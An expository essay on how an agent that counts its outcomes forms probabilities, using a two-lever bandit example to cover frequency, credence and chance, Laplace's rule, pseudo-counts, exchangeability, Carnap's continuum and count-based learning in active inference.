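# An agent's own counts as its subjective probabilities, and how they differ from an observer's description of it

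## An agent that counts, and two questions about its probabilities

A subjective probability is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An agent that counts what has happened to it can produce a number on the same scale by dividing its successes by its tries. An observer can also assign probabilities to the events around the agent, to its next move and to what it believes. The agent's probabilities often differ from the observer's, and neither is necessarily mistaken. Probability theory, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind each study part of this subject.

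An agent is in a box with two levers. Pressing a lever sometimes brings food, and the agent keeps a tally for each one. So far it has got food on 12 of 20 presses of the left lever and 1 of 5 presses of the right. It presses the lever with the better record nine times in ten, and the other lever otherwise. A modeller is an observer who describes the agent with a probabilistic model. She built the box and knows that each lever brings food with probability 0.5.

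From its tally, the agent estimates the probability of food after a press as 12/20, or 0.6, for the left lever and 1/5, or 0.2, for the right. By those figures the left lever is three times as good. The modeller has 0.5 for both and knows that they are equally good.

The agent has pressed left on 20 of its 25 turns, so its past presses give a probability of 0.8 that it will press left next. Its rule gives 0.9, because the left lever currently has the better record. Both figures are for the same press, and again neither results from a miscount.

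| | From the tally | From the mechanism (the lever's, or the agent's rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Food after a left press | 12/20 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Food after a right press | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agent presses left next | 20/25 = 0.8 | 0.9 |

Researchers call this kind of set-up a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. In the usual version, as the New Jersey Institute of Technology describes it, one lever is more likely to deliver the higher reward, and the subject has to decide when to stop trying both and settle on one. In this box neither lever is better, but the agent can't know that at the start, and its tally so far suggests that one is.

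### What is in the box

"Agent" has a broad meaning in this literature. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) applies the word to humans, animals and even plants, as well as to AI systems. An agent only has to take turns with an environment, sending out one action from a finite set and receiving one observation from another finite set at each time step. From here on, "percept" means one such observation, sorted into one of the categories the agent distinguishes. The lever agent has two percepts (food, no food) and two actions (left, right).

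The agent's history is the full sequence of its percepts and actions, here 25 presses and their results, in order. Its count store is the part of its state that records how often things have occurred, here four numbers: 12 left presses with food, 8 left presses without, 1 right press with food, and 4 right presses without. The store doesn't record order, so about 33 billion different histories would produce these same four numbers. An agent that got food on its first 12 left presses and none on the next 8 has the same store as an agent whose 12 successes on the left were evenly spread.

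*Agents and Devices* (2018) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the past. One standard policy it describes, ε-greedy, takes a best action with probability 1 − ε. The lever agent follows this policy with ε = 0.1, where the best action is the one with the best record so far. If ε were 0, the agent would not choose the right lever again for as long as the left one had the better record.

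An observer can write down an agent's policy, the probability of each action given each percept, without examining the agent's internals. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (2011) calls this the external view. If those probabilities change over time, the agent must have some memory, and an internal description has to explain how the agent's history built up that memory and how the memory produces the probabilities. For the lever agent, the external view is "left, with probability 0.9", and the internal description contains four counts, two divisions and a comparison.

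A model, finally, assigns probabilities to the ways things might go. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* an agent's environment model is a probability distribution ρ over histories, and the predicted probability of an observation o, after history h and action a, is

P(o | h, a) = ρ(hao) / Σ ρ(hao′),

where the sum runs over every observation o′ that could come next. In words: take the weight of the history that continues with a left press and food, and divide by the combined weight of the two histories that continue with a left press and either result. If the agent lets its raw counts serve as the weights, it gets 12/(12 + 8) = 0.6. (There are good reasons to correct raw counts before dividing.) The modeller's model also contains the mechanism that pays out the food. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) locates the difference between an intrinsic and an extrinsic point of view in just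 this: the agent does not know the mechanisms of its world.

### Frequency, credence and chance

The figures in the table are all probabilities, but not all in the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident an agent is, and a physical quantity that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. It treats frequency as one account of the physical quantity. For an agent that counts, it is more useful to treat frequency separately from both credence and chance. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), insists that these three are distinct.

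A relative frequency is a count divided by the total it belongs to. The 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 are relative frequencies, and they are indisputable as reports of what happened. Finite frequentists go further and say that a probability is just a relative frequency. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn wrote of the proportion of male and female births that "probability is nothing but that proportion".

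This view quickly runs into trouble. It implies that a lever nobody has pressed has no probability of delivering food, and that a lever pressed once has a probability of either 0 or 1. The right lever was pressed five times, so its probability had to be a multiple of 0.2 and could not have been 0.5. The answer also depends on how events are grouped. If the two levers are pooled, food came 13 times in 25, or 0.52, which happens to be very close to the modeller's figure. And some ratios are, in the encyclopedia's phrase, "mere tallies". Its example is a class made up of its author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half of the class is under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that the author has a probability of one half of being that short. Some frequentists instead use the frequency that would emerge if the trials went on forever. That could allow a probability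 of 0.5, but it relies on a record that no agent will ever have.

A credence is a degree of belief. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed the classic way to measure it, which uses bets. An agent's credence in food is 0.2 if 0.2 units is the price at which it would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit when food comes. Credences that break the rules of probability expose the agent to a sure loss. Suppose that, after a left press, the agent had a credence of 0.6 in food and 0.6 in no food. It would pay 1.2 units for the two bets together and get back 1, whether or not food came. An agent that uses relative frequencies as its credences avoids this sure loss, because shares of a total add up to 1.

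But that standard is easy to meet. Orthodox subjectivists allow any credences that obey the probability rules, provided the agent updates them properly on new evidence, so an agent could keep a perfect tally and believe something else. In an example from Lewis, a coin has an off-centre weight, it has come up heads 86 times in 100, and duplicates of it have come up heads about 90% of the time over thousands of tosses. Somebody knows all this and is still quite sure that the coin is fair. Lewis says this person's credence in heads on the next toss should be 50%, which is 36 percentage points below the coin's known frequency of heads. He grants that it may well be unreasonable to remain sure the coin is fair, and claims only that the 50% follows for someone who does.

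Chance is the probability with which the world itself produces an outcome. In Lewis's sense, a single toss or a single atom can have a chance, regardless of what anyone believes about it and of whether any similar coins or atoms exist. Strictly, the chance belongs to the whole set-up (coin, tosser, air, landing surface), and it changes with time. Someone who picks turnings in a labyrinth by coin toss may have a 42% chance at 11:00 of reaching the centre by noon, 26% at 11:30 after straying into a bad region, 78% at 11:45, and 100% from 11:49, when they arrive. Similarly, the chance of food is 0.5 just before the press, then 1 if the food drops or 0 if it doesn't. Chance also differs from frequency, because a run of presses that each have a chance of 0.5 has some chance of producing any frequency, including one in five.

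Lewis ties credence to chance with what he calls the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x.

Here C is a reasonable initial credence function, A is the outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E is any further evidence that bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. If you are sure that the chance is x and have no advance news of the result, your credence should be x. So the modeller's 0.5 is both the chance that the lever pays and, because she knows that chance, her own degree of belief that it will. If she were unsure of the chance, she would average the possible values, weighting each by her credence in it. In Lewis's example, a person gives 27% credence to a 50% chance of heads, 22% to a 35% chance and 51% to an 80% chance, so their credence in heads is 62%.

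The principle does not require the agent's figure to be 0.5. Lewis says it would be absurd if a coin's being fair settled everyone's credence at 50%, whether or not they thought it fair. The agent has no information about the payout mechanism beyond its 25 presses, so its figure can differ from the modeller's without breaking any rule of Lewis's.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that not all of these concepts are intelligible, and Lewis himself thought that chances strictly between 0 and 1 cannot exist in a deterministic world. If the box is deterministic, he would have to say that the modeller's 0.5 is not a chance. Others, such as Barry Loewer, allow chances in a deterministic world by attaching them to its starting conditions. The example takes the 0.5 as given.

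### Four questions that are easy to run together

A remark like "the agent will probably go for the food on the left" could be an answer to any of these:

1. How likely is food after a press? The chance is 0.5 for either lever.
2. How likely does the agent take food to be? 0.6 on the left and 0.2 on the right, if its credences follow its tally.
3. How likely is the agent to press left? 0.9 by its rule, 0.8 by its record.
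4. What entitles anyone to call a number in the agent its belief? No figure in the table bears on this.

An agent's probability of acting can differ from its degree of confidence. The rule here depends only on which record is higher, so an agent that presses left nine times in ten would do so just as often if the records stood at 0.6 and 0.59. An observer who sees that frequency therefore cannot infer that the agent is 90% sure the left lever is better.

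The slip is just as easy in the other direction, because the same tally can drive very different behaviour. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, gave a two-armed bandit to the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with no neurons. The cell could spread along two strips of agar blocks, and in most of the tests one strip had more oat-flavoured food sites than the other. They then compared ten candidate rules for predicting where it would move next, several of which use nothing but counts of rewarded and unrewarded sites on each side. Three of these give three different answers for the lever tally (leaving out the one extra observation that Reid and colleagues add to each count):

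| Rule | What it does | Probability of pressing left |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | Takes the side with the better success rate | 1 |
| Relative successes | Chooses in proportion to the number of successes | 12/13 ≈ 0.92 |
| Relative means | Chooses in proportion to the success rates | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 |

They also allow for the cell departing from its rule on some share of its moves. The lever agent follows the "highest mean" rule but departs from it on one move in ten.

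The data favoured a rule on which the cell exploits each side in proportion to the reward it has found there. This is good evidence about question 3 for slime moulds, but much weaker evidence about questions 2 and 4. Two of the ten models include a function for what a rational agent would believe about the density of food, but the favoured one, "relative successes", does not. The counts are in the researchers' equations, and a good fit does not show that anything inside the cell functions as a count. Reid and colleagues do suggest that the principles of decision-making, "and even cognition", extend to organisms like this one, but the model comparison alone is not enough to support that claim.

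In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) examine the gap between belief and behaviour using a simulated agent whose beliefs they specified. The agent lives on a ring of 16 cells, with a sensor that reads only High or Low and a motor that tries to move it one way or the other. Each of its internal states represents a probability distribution over the cells it might be in. The study varied how much computation the agent used to estimate its position, from 20 to 100 rounds of adjustment per time step. With less computation, the estimates were noticeably worse, yet over 500 time steps the agents spent their time in very similar places. An observer who saw only their movements would have struggled to tell which agents had the better-founded beliefs.

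McGregor and colleagues write that there is nothing "agentive" in the equations, which would describe any two systems that affect each other. The agent's beliefs enter when the theorist assigns a cognitive interpretation, a mapping from the agent's internal states to probability distributions. McGregor and colleagues say this interpretation should be kept distinct from the physical workings of the system. Under the interpretation, the probabilities express the agent's own uncertainty, not the objective probability of anything in the simulation.

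Likewise, the lever-pressing agent's tally does not by itself show that the agent has beliefs, let alone that it is conscious. A card with 12, 8, 1 and 4 written on it holds the same tally, and nobody would say that the card expects food on the left. Unlike the card, the agent uses its counts to choose its next press. Whether that is enough to make them beliefs, and beliefs about food in particular, depends on what gives a mental state its content, which philosophers dispute. Until that is settled, we can safely report 0.6 as a summary of the agent's record, but it is the agent's credence only if the counts are beliefs about food.

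## Turning counts into probabilities

Dividing 12 by 20 gives a reasonable probability for the left lever, but plain division works badly at the start. It gives no probability before the first press and only 0 or 1 just after it. If that press brought food, the probability would be 1, and the agent would pay a full unit for a bet that returns at most one unit.

A related problem is that plain division gives probability 0 to any percept that has not yet occurred, and so to every history that contains it. When such a percept occurs, the agent is in a history that it had ruled out, and the formula for its next prediction divides by zero.

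The usual repair is to add something to each count before dividing. The oldest version adds 1.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Let p be the unknown probability of food after a left press. Suppose that the agent starts with a uniform prior, which means that it treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and that the presses are independent once p is fixed. A particular sequence with r successes in m presses then has probability p^r (1 − p)^(m−r). The agent doesn't know p, so it averages over all the possible values:

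∫₀¹ p^r (1 − p)^(m−r) dp = r! (m − r)! / (m + 1)!

To get the probability that the next press succeeds, take the same average for the sequence with one more success on the end, and divide it by the average for the sequence so far:

[(r + 1)! (m − r)! / (m + 2)!] ÷ [r! (m − r)! / (m + 1)!] = (r + 1) / (m + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives the lever agent a probability of 13/22, or 0.591, for food after a left press and 2/7, or 0.286, after a right press. A lever that nobody has pressed gets 1/2, and one success in one try gives 2/3.

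Both estimates are now closer to the modeller's 0.5 than the raw 0.6 and 0.2 were, but the agent has learned nothing new about the levers. The rule moves every estimate towards 0.5, which happens to be the true chance in this box. If the right lever's true chance were 0.1, the correction would have made that estimate worse.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that the many people who ridiculed this tended to leave out Laplace's next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates days and seasons. His figure was for a person who, like the lever agent, has only the repetitions to go on.

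A finite version of the rule avoids averaging over p, which one might object to because p is a fact about the mechanism that the agent can't observe. An urn holds n balls, each black or white, and every possible number of black balls is equally likely. Someone draws m balls at random without putting them back, and r are black. The probability that the next is black is again (r + 1)/(m + 2), whatever the size of the urn. Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier found this in 1799, and C. D. Broad found it again in 1918. So an agent that will press the left lever 1,000 times in its life can treat every total of successes from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely, and every ordering of successes and failures with the same total as equally likely, and get 13/22 without any opinion about a hidden p.

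### Other pseudo-counts

Nothing forces the agent to add exactly 1. The uniform prior belongs to a family called the Beta distributions, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). Updating one is just addition: each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. The Dirichlet distributions do the same job for any fixed number of categories. If category i has occurred nᵢ times in N trials, and the prior gives it the pseudo-count aᵢ, its predictive probability is

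(nᵢ + aᵢ) / (N + Σa),

where Σa is the sum of all the pseudo-counts. Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler, in *Inferring Markov Chains*, rewrite this kind of estimate as a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior expectation, with weights N and Σa. For the left lever under Laplace's rule, that is 20 parts of 0.6 to 2 parts of 0.5.

The choice can matter a great deal. Here is the same tally with different pseudo-counts, the same pair for both levers:

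| Pseudo-counts (food, no food) | Food after left | Food after right |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (plain division) | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| ½, ½ | 0.595 | 0.250 |
| 1, 1 (Laplace) | 0.591 | 0.286 |
| 10, 10 | 0.550 | 0.440 |
| 1, 9 | 0.433 | 0.133 |
| 19, 1 | 0.775 | 0.800 |

In the last row, the order of the levers is reversed. An agent that starts out very optimistic about both levers will favour the right one, where it has had food once in five presses, over the left, where it has had food 12 times in 20, because five presses reduce its optimism less than twenty do. Its rule is to press the lever it rates higher nine times in ten, so it would usually press the right lever, while the other agents, with the same counts, would usually press the left.

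The store also determines how uncertain each estimate is. With Laplace's prior, the standard deviation of the agent's distribution for p is about 0.10 for the left lever and 0.16 for the right. As Strelioff and colleagues warn, such a spread describes which values of p are still consistent with the data, not fluctuations in the lever.

### When totals are enough

By keeping only its four counts, the lever agent treats all the histories that could have produced them as interchangeable, and that is an assumption about the world. Its standard form is exchangeability. A sequence of results is exchangeable if its probability stays the same however one reorders it:

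P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x_σ(1), …, x_σ(n)) for every permutation σ.

Under Laplace's rule, the probability of a whole sequence depends only on how many times each outcome occurs, although the predictions along the way depend on the order. The sequence food, nothing, food, food has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. The sequence food, food, food, nothing has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is also 1/20.

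De Finetti proved in 1931 that an infinite sequence of two-valued results is exchangeable exactly when its probabilities take the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ p^h (1 − p)^(n−h) dμ(p),

where h is the number of successes and μ is a distribution over p that the sequence's probabilities determine uniquely. In words, anyone who thinks that order is irrelevant, however long the sequence gets, must bet like someone who believes in a fixed unknown chance and has a prior over it. The agent doesn't need the concept of chance to do this. It only has to be indifferent to order. For a subject about what an agent can do with its own record, this seems to me the most important theorem there is.

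The word "infinite" matters because the colours of cards drawn from a shuffled pack without replacement are exchangeable, but each red card makes the next red card less likely. Zabell (1984), in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, shows that the formula for predictive probabilities still covers this case if the pseudo-counts are negative. Negative pseudo-counts work only for a sequence that must end, as this one does. With −26 for each colour, the probability of a second red after a first is (1 − 26)/(1 − 52) = 25/51, the correct value.

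The lever agent assumes somewhat less than full exchangeability, because it keeps a separate tally for each lever. It treats left presses as interchangeable with each other, and right presses likewise, but not left with right. If it pooled the two tallies, Laplace's rule would give 14/27, or 0.519, for both levers. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, describes de Finetti's treatment of the same situation with two coins that may be similar without being identical. A prior that links their biases lets tosses of one coin influence predictions about the other, and this influence fades as tosses of each coin accumulate.

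### Johnson's postulate and Carnap's continuum

Exchangeability tells the agent that it may use totals, but leaves open what it should do with them, since μ could be any distribution. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson looked for a further assumption that would settle the formula. In 1924 he assumed that every possible set of totals is equally likely, which gives (nᵢ + 1)/(N + t) for t categories. He was not satisfied with this, and an article published in 1932, after his death, contained a weaker assumption that I. J. Good later named the sufficientness postulate:

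P(next is i | history) = fᵢ(nᵢ, N).

The probability of a category depends only on how often that category has occurred and on the number of trials, not on how the remaining trials were divided among the other categories.

Johnson only sketched his proof, which Zabell completed in a 1984 paper. Take three categories and keep the total fixed, but suppose that one observation had fallen in category i instead of category j. The third category's count is unchanged, so its probability is too. The three probabilities must still add up to 1, so i gains exactly what j loses. This holds for every pair of categories, so one more observation raises any category's probability by the same amount, whatever its count. The probability is therefore a linear function of the count, and renaming its constants gives the Dirichlet formula. The proof also requires exchangeability, a positive probability for every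 finite sequence, and trials that are not independent of each other, since the agent would learn nothing from independent trials.

The lever agent has only two percepts, and with two categories the postulate imposes no restriction. Once the agent knows the total and the number of times it got food, it also knows the number of times it didn't, so there is no other count to ignore. We therefore have to assume the straight line outright.

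With more categories, the postulate can be wrong. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, gives the example of a die known to be biased towards one face, with the other five equally likely, though we don't know which face is favoured. In 100 throws the first face comes up 20 times. If the other faces came up 16 times each, the first is probably the favoured one, and its probability is about 0.2. If the second face came up 40 times, the second is the favoured one, and the best estimate for the first is the average of the five ordinary faces, 0.12. The estimate for the first face therefore depends on the counts of the other faces as well as its own. Alan Turing seems to have been the first to notice, during his wartime codebreaking, that this sort of information is useful.

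The philosopher Rudolf Carnap reached much the same formulas from a different starting point. He wanted an inductive logic, in which the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence would be as much a matter of logic as whether one sentence implies another. His continuum of inductive methods, published in 1952, can be written

(nᵢ + λ/t) / (N + λ).

Here λ is the total of the pseudo-counts, shared equally among the t categories. As λ approaches 0, the formula approaches plain division, and as λ grows without limit, the agent stops learning. In the table above, the rows with equal pseudo-counts have λ = 0, 1, 2 and 20. In 1950 Carnap championed one member of this family, with a pseudo-count of 1 for every category, and he eventually allowed unequal pseudo-counts as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he had read Johnson's 1924 passage on exchangeability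 and taken notes on it, but had evidently forgotten doing so by the time he introduced the same requirement himself.

### When order matters

Some levers produce outcomes that are plainly not exchangeable. Suppose the left lever gives food on every other press, starting with the first. After ten presses, an agent that keeps only totals has counted five presses with food and five without, so Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 6/12, or 0.5, for food on the eleventh. Its estimate will stay near 0.5 for as long as the pattern continues.

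An agent that counts transitions does much better. So far, the result after nothing has been food all four times, and the result after food has been nothing all five times. The last result was nothing, so the agent applies Laplace's rule to the four results that followed nothing and gives food a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.83.

De Finetti's theorem has a version for transition counts. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, consider processes in which any two sequences with the same starting state and the same transition counts are equally probable. They prove that a recurrent process, roughly one that keeps returning to its starting state, has this property if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the current one. So an agent that treats only transition counts as relevant must bet as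 if it believed in fixed but unknown transition probabilities. Real records are finite, but Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, shows that the result holds approximately for any shorter stretch of a finite stationary sequence.

The agent could go further and condition on its last k percepts, using a separate set of counts for each possible run of k. The number of sets grows quickly with k. With two percepts and k = 10, there are 1,024 possible runs, and after a few dozen presses nearly all of them have no data, so their probabilities depend only on the pseudo-counts.

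Bayesian methods can choose k from the data by comparing how probable each model made the record. For the alternating lever, Laplace's rule gives the ten results a probability of 1/2,772 when applied to totals and 1/60 when applied to transitions (counting 1/2 for the first result). If the agent started with equal credence in the two models, it should now be about 98% confident in the one with transitions. But it needs the transition counts to work this out, so an agent that has kept only totals can't tell from its records that totals are not enough.

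### Percepts of a kind never met before

Pseudo-counts give some probability to a percept the agent hasn't yet received, but only if the agent has a category for it. If pressing the left lever one day produces a marble, the lever agent will have assigned that outcome no probability, because it has no category for marbles.

In 1838, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a solution, which was to keep one extra slot for "something new". With t kinds known at the start, a known kind gets probability (nᵢ + 1)/(N + t + 1), and the extra slot gets 1/(N + t + 1). De Morgan didn't explain why these numbers are right. Zabell's 1992 paper gives a justification, using a theorem that J. F. C. Kingman proved in 1978 for work in genetics.

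The difficulty is that an agent can't have prior beliefs about marbles if it has never thought of marbles. Zabell's answer is that it can still have beliefs about patterns of recurrence. In one of his examples there are ten observations. The first kind appears at times 1 and 7, the second at 2, 5 and 10, the third only at 3, the fourth at 4, 8 and 9, and the fifth only at 6. This describes a partition of the ten times into groups, and the agent can give partitions a probability in advance without knowing what any of the kinds will be. The counterpart of exchangeability is to treat two partitions as equally likely whenever their groups have the same sizes. Kingman's theorem describes every set of beliefs of this sort, and a standard choice of prior then gives

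nᵢ / (N + θ) for a kind already met, and θ / (N + θ) for a new one.

With θ = 1 and no kinds known at the start, this is De Morgan's rule. After 20 left presses, the lever agent would assign probability 12/21 to food, 8/21 to no food and 1/21 to an outcome it has never seen.

The chance of a new kind in this formula depends on the number of trials and θ, not on how many kinds have turned up. After 20 trials, an agent that has met 20 kinds gives a new one the same probability as an agent that has met only two, which is hard to accept as a general policy. The agent could put a prior on θ and learn θ from the record, but then it would need a source for that prior.

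### Counts that fade

Exchangeability also fails if the world changes. Suppose the left lever delivered food on the agent's first 12 presses and on none of the next 8, perhaps because the hopper is empty. The tally is still 12 out of 20 and Laplace's rule still gives 0.591, but few people would bet on food at those odds after eight failures in a row.

A simple remedy is for the agent to multiply all its counts for that lever by a factor γ slightly below 1 before recording each new result. With γ = 0.9, the most recent press counts for 1, the one before it for 0.9, and the one before that for 0.81. After the 12 early successes and 8 recent failures, the success count is 3.09 and the failure count is 5.70. With pseudo-counts of 1 and 1, the estimate is 4.09/10.78, or 0.38. If the failures had come first, it would be 0.76. The agent stores no more numbers than before, but they now contain some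 information about the order of the results.

With fading, however, the agent's probabilities never converge. With γ = 0.9, its total count can't rise above 10, however long it keeps pressing the lever. If the lever has a constant chance of 0.5, the faded frequency will keep varying around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, whereas an agent with ordinary counts would converge to 0.5. Fading therefore violates a condition that Huttegger calls Reichenbach's axiom, which requires predictive probabilities to converge to the limiting frequency if there is one. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the chances in the agent's world will change, and the choice of γ amounts to a guess about how quickly they do.

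### Do these probabilities come from experience alone?

Every rule above relies on something besides the agent's experience to turn counts into probabilities. The record of the left lever contains 12 successes and 8 failures, but not the pseudo-counts, the assumption that order is irrelevant, or the decision to sort percepts into food and no food.

Whether a choice of pseudo-counts is neutral depends on what you take the possibilities to be. The uniform prior was supposed to be neutral because it treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Carnap's system with four objects, each of which has or lacks some property. There are 16 complete descriptions, which fall into 5 groups according to how many of the objects have the property. If the objects are four presses and the property is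 producing food, an agent that treats the 5 totals as equally likely will, after three successes, give a probability of 4/5 to a fourth, as Laplace's rule does. An agent that treats the 16 sequences as equally likely applies the same principle but can't learn, because it will give a fourth success a probability of 1/2 whatever the first three presses brought.

The number of counts a prior adds also depends on the convention used. Strelioff and colleagues define "fake counts" as the pseudo-counts minus 1, so under their convention the uniform prior adds no fake counts and plain division adds −1 to each category.

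The categories make a difference too. If the agent distinguished "nothing, with a click" from "nothing, in silence", it would have three percepts, and adding 1 to each count would give 13/23 for food after a left press instead of 13/22. Before any presses it would have 1/3 instead of 1/2. (What makes two percepts count as the same for an agent is a further question.)

A real agent's starting pseudo-counts may well come from earlier experience, but the rule it used to learn from that experience also needed pseudo-counts and categories. For example, an agent that had met hundreds of levers could reasonably start with pseudo-counts that reflect how often levers pay. Zabell's 1984 paper reports that Francis Edgeworth and Karl Pearson defended the uniform prior in a similar way, arguing that experience often shows it to be roughly right.

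In his early work, Carnap thought that rationality requires anyone who has no evidence about order to assume exchangeability. De Finetti thought of exchangeability as a personal judgement about the situation, and Huttegger adds that such a judgement presupposes knowledge of the situation. On de Finetti's view, an agent is reasonable if the way it learns fits the assumptions it actually holds, and there are no further assumptions that everyone must share. The alternating lever seems to support de Finetti, because someone who has no idea how a lever works has no more reason to rule out alternation than to expect it.

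### When the prior stops mattering

Bayesians usually reply that none of this matters much in the long run, because the prior's share of the estimate, Σa/(N + Σa), shrinks as N grows. Two agents with pseudo-counts of 1, 1 and 19, 1 for the left lever have estimates of 0.591 and 0.775 after the 20 presses on record. After a total of 2,000 presses, 1,000 of which brought food, their estimates would be 0.500 and 0.504. De Finetti similarly showed that, for exchangeable sequences in general, updating almost any prior on enough observations produces a distribution sharply peaked around the observed frequency.

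This is a good reply about the pseudo-counts, but it has conditions. "Enough" can mean millions of presses for an agent with a million pseudo-counts. The agents also have to share their categories and agree on whether order matters. On the alternating lever, for example, an agent that counts totals and one that counts transitions disagree more as the data accumulate.

Data also cannot raise a probability that starts at 0. The uniform prior is spread over a continuum of values, so it gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that the lever always pays. After 20 successes in 20 presses, Laplace's rule gives 21/41 to another 20 in a row and about 2% to another 1,000. The probability that the lever always pays is still 0, and would be even after a billion successes. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2024) discusses an alternative, proposed by the biologist J.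 B. S. Haldane in 1932, that gives such generalisations a positive probability. For instance, an agent could put half its initial credence on "always pays" and spread the other half evenly over the values of p. After 20 successes, its credence in "always pays" would be 21/22, and a single failure would reduce it to 0. Zabell (1989) argues that this is no less neutral than the uniform prior, because giving a law probability 0 amounts to being certain that it is false.

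The reply also fails when the real counts fade. If γ = 0.9, they never total more than 10, so pseudo-counts of 1 and 1 that don't fade always have at least a sixth of the weight.

An agent also has to keep collecting data on each option. The lever agent presses the lever with the worse record one time in ten, which is enough to eventually correct its low estimate for the right lever. If it always pressed the lever with the better record, it would almost certainly never press the right lever again. Its estimate for the left lever would approach 0.5, while its estimate for the right would stay at 2/7, where two of the seven counts came from the prior.

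## How agents store counts and use them

The lever agent first estimates how often each lever pays, then applies a separate rule to choose between them. Many learning agents work like this. Others skip the estimate and divide their counts to get the odds of their next action directly. The four designs below, from neuroscience, game theory, economics and physics, include both kinds.

### Active inference

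Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators. The agent can't see the state of its world directly, so it uses a model to infer which hidden state produced its observations. *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2025) describes the version with a finite number of states. The agent's model has three tables of probabilities: how likely each observation is in each state, how likely each state is to follow another after a given action, and how likely each state is at the start.

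Each table has a table of counts behind it. At the end of an episode the agent goes back over its observations and actions and adds to the counts. Since it can't be sure which states it was in, it splits each count among them according to how probable it thinks they were. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) calls the results "soft counts". For observations, the rule is

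α′ᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ + Σ_τ 1[o_τ = i] · q(s_τ = j).

Here αᵢⱼ is the count for observation i in state j, and q(s_τ = j) is the agent's probability that it was in state j at time τ. The bracket is 1 if the agent observed i at that time and 0 if it didn't. To get the probability of each observation in a state, the agent divides that observation's count by the total for the state, which is the Dirichlet formula again.

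Suppose the lever agent thinks the hopper behind the left lever is equally likely to be full or empty. Its counts, including pseudo-counts, are 3 food and 1 no food for a full hopper, and 1 food and 3 no food for an empty one. The agent presses the lever and gets food. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the hopper was full is now 0.75, so it adds 0.75 to the food count for "full" and 0.25 to the food count for "empty". Its estimated probability of food rises from 0.75 to 3.75/4.75, or 0.789, for a full hopper, and from 0.25 to 1.25/4.25, or 0.294, for an empty one.

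This is an approximation because, as van Oostrum and colleagues point out, the exact result of Bayes' rule is no longer a Dirichlet distribution. The hopper was either full or empty, and the whole count belongs to whichever state it was in. Averaging over the two cases gives 0.788 and 0.288, so the error here is small.

I think the more important change is that soft counts record what the agent believed had happened, whereas the lever agent's original four numbers recorded what did happen. Two agents with identical percepts but different starting counts will therefore add different amounts. An agent that began with the same counts for "full" and "empty" would split every result equally between them and never learn that they differ. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, the agent also chooses whether to add a count at all, and is more likely to add it if it expects to gain information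 by doing so.

The agent then uses its model to choose what to do. For each possible sequence of future actions (a "policy" in the active inference literature, but a "plan" here), it works out which observations to expect. It gives the plan a score G, the expected free energy, which is low when the agent expects the plan to lead to observations it prefers and to provide information about the hidden states. It picks a plan with probability proportional to e^(−G).

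The 2024 version of *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* works through an example in which an agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm. The agent gives each arm a probability of 0.5 of holding the reward, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm it is. When the probabilities of plans that start with the same move are added up, the agent has a probability of 0.30 of going to the cue, 0.27 of going to each arm, and 0.15 of staying put. If the cue points right, the agent becomes certain that the reward is on the right, and its most probable next move is to go there. The agent uses its belief about the maze, the 0.5, to help calculate its tendency to act, such as the 0.30 for going to the cue.

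The size of the counts can matter as well as their ratio. In *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023), plans also score higher if the agent expects them to change its probability tables. Under Laplace's rule, one more press would move the lever agent's estimate from 0.591 to either 0.609 or 0.565 for the left lever, and from 0.286 to either 0.375 or 0.250 for the right lever. An agent that values this information therefore has a reason to press right even though it expects less food there.

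In some versions, the agent also counts its own plans. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) describes habits as something an agent learns by observing its own goal-directed behaviour. In *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* (Chen, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2020), the agent counts how often it performs each plan, and a higher count makes the plan more likely whatever its score. If the two levers had equal scores, an agent with a record of 20 left presses and 5 right ones would press left about 80% of the time.

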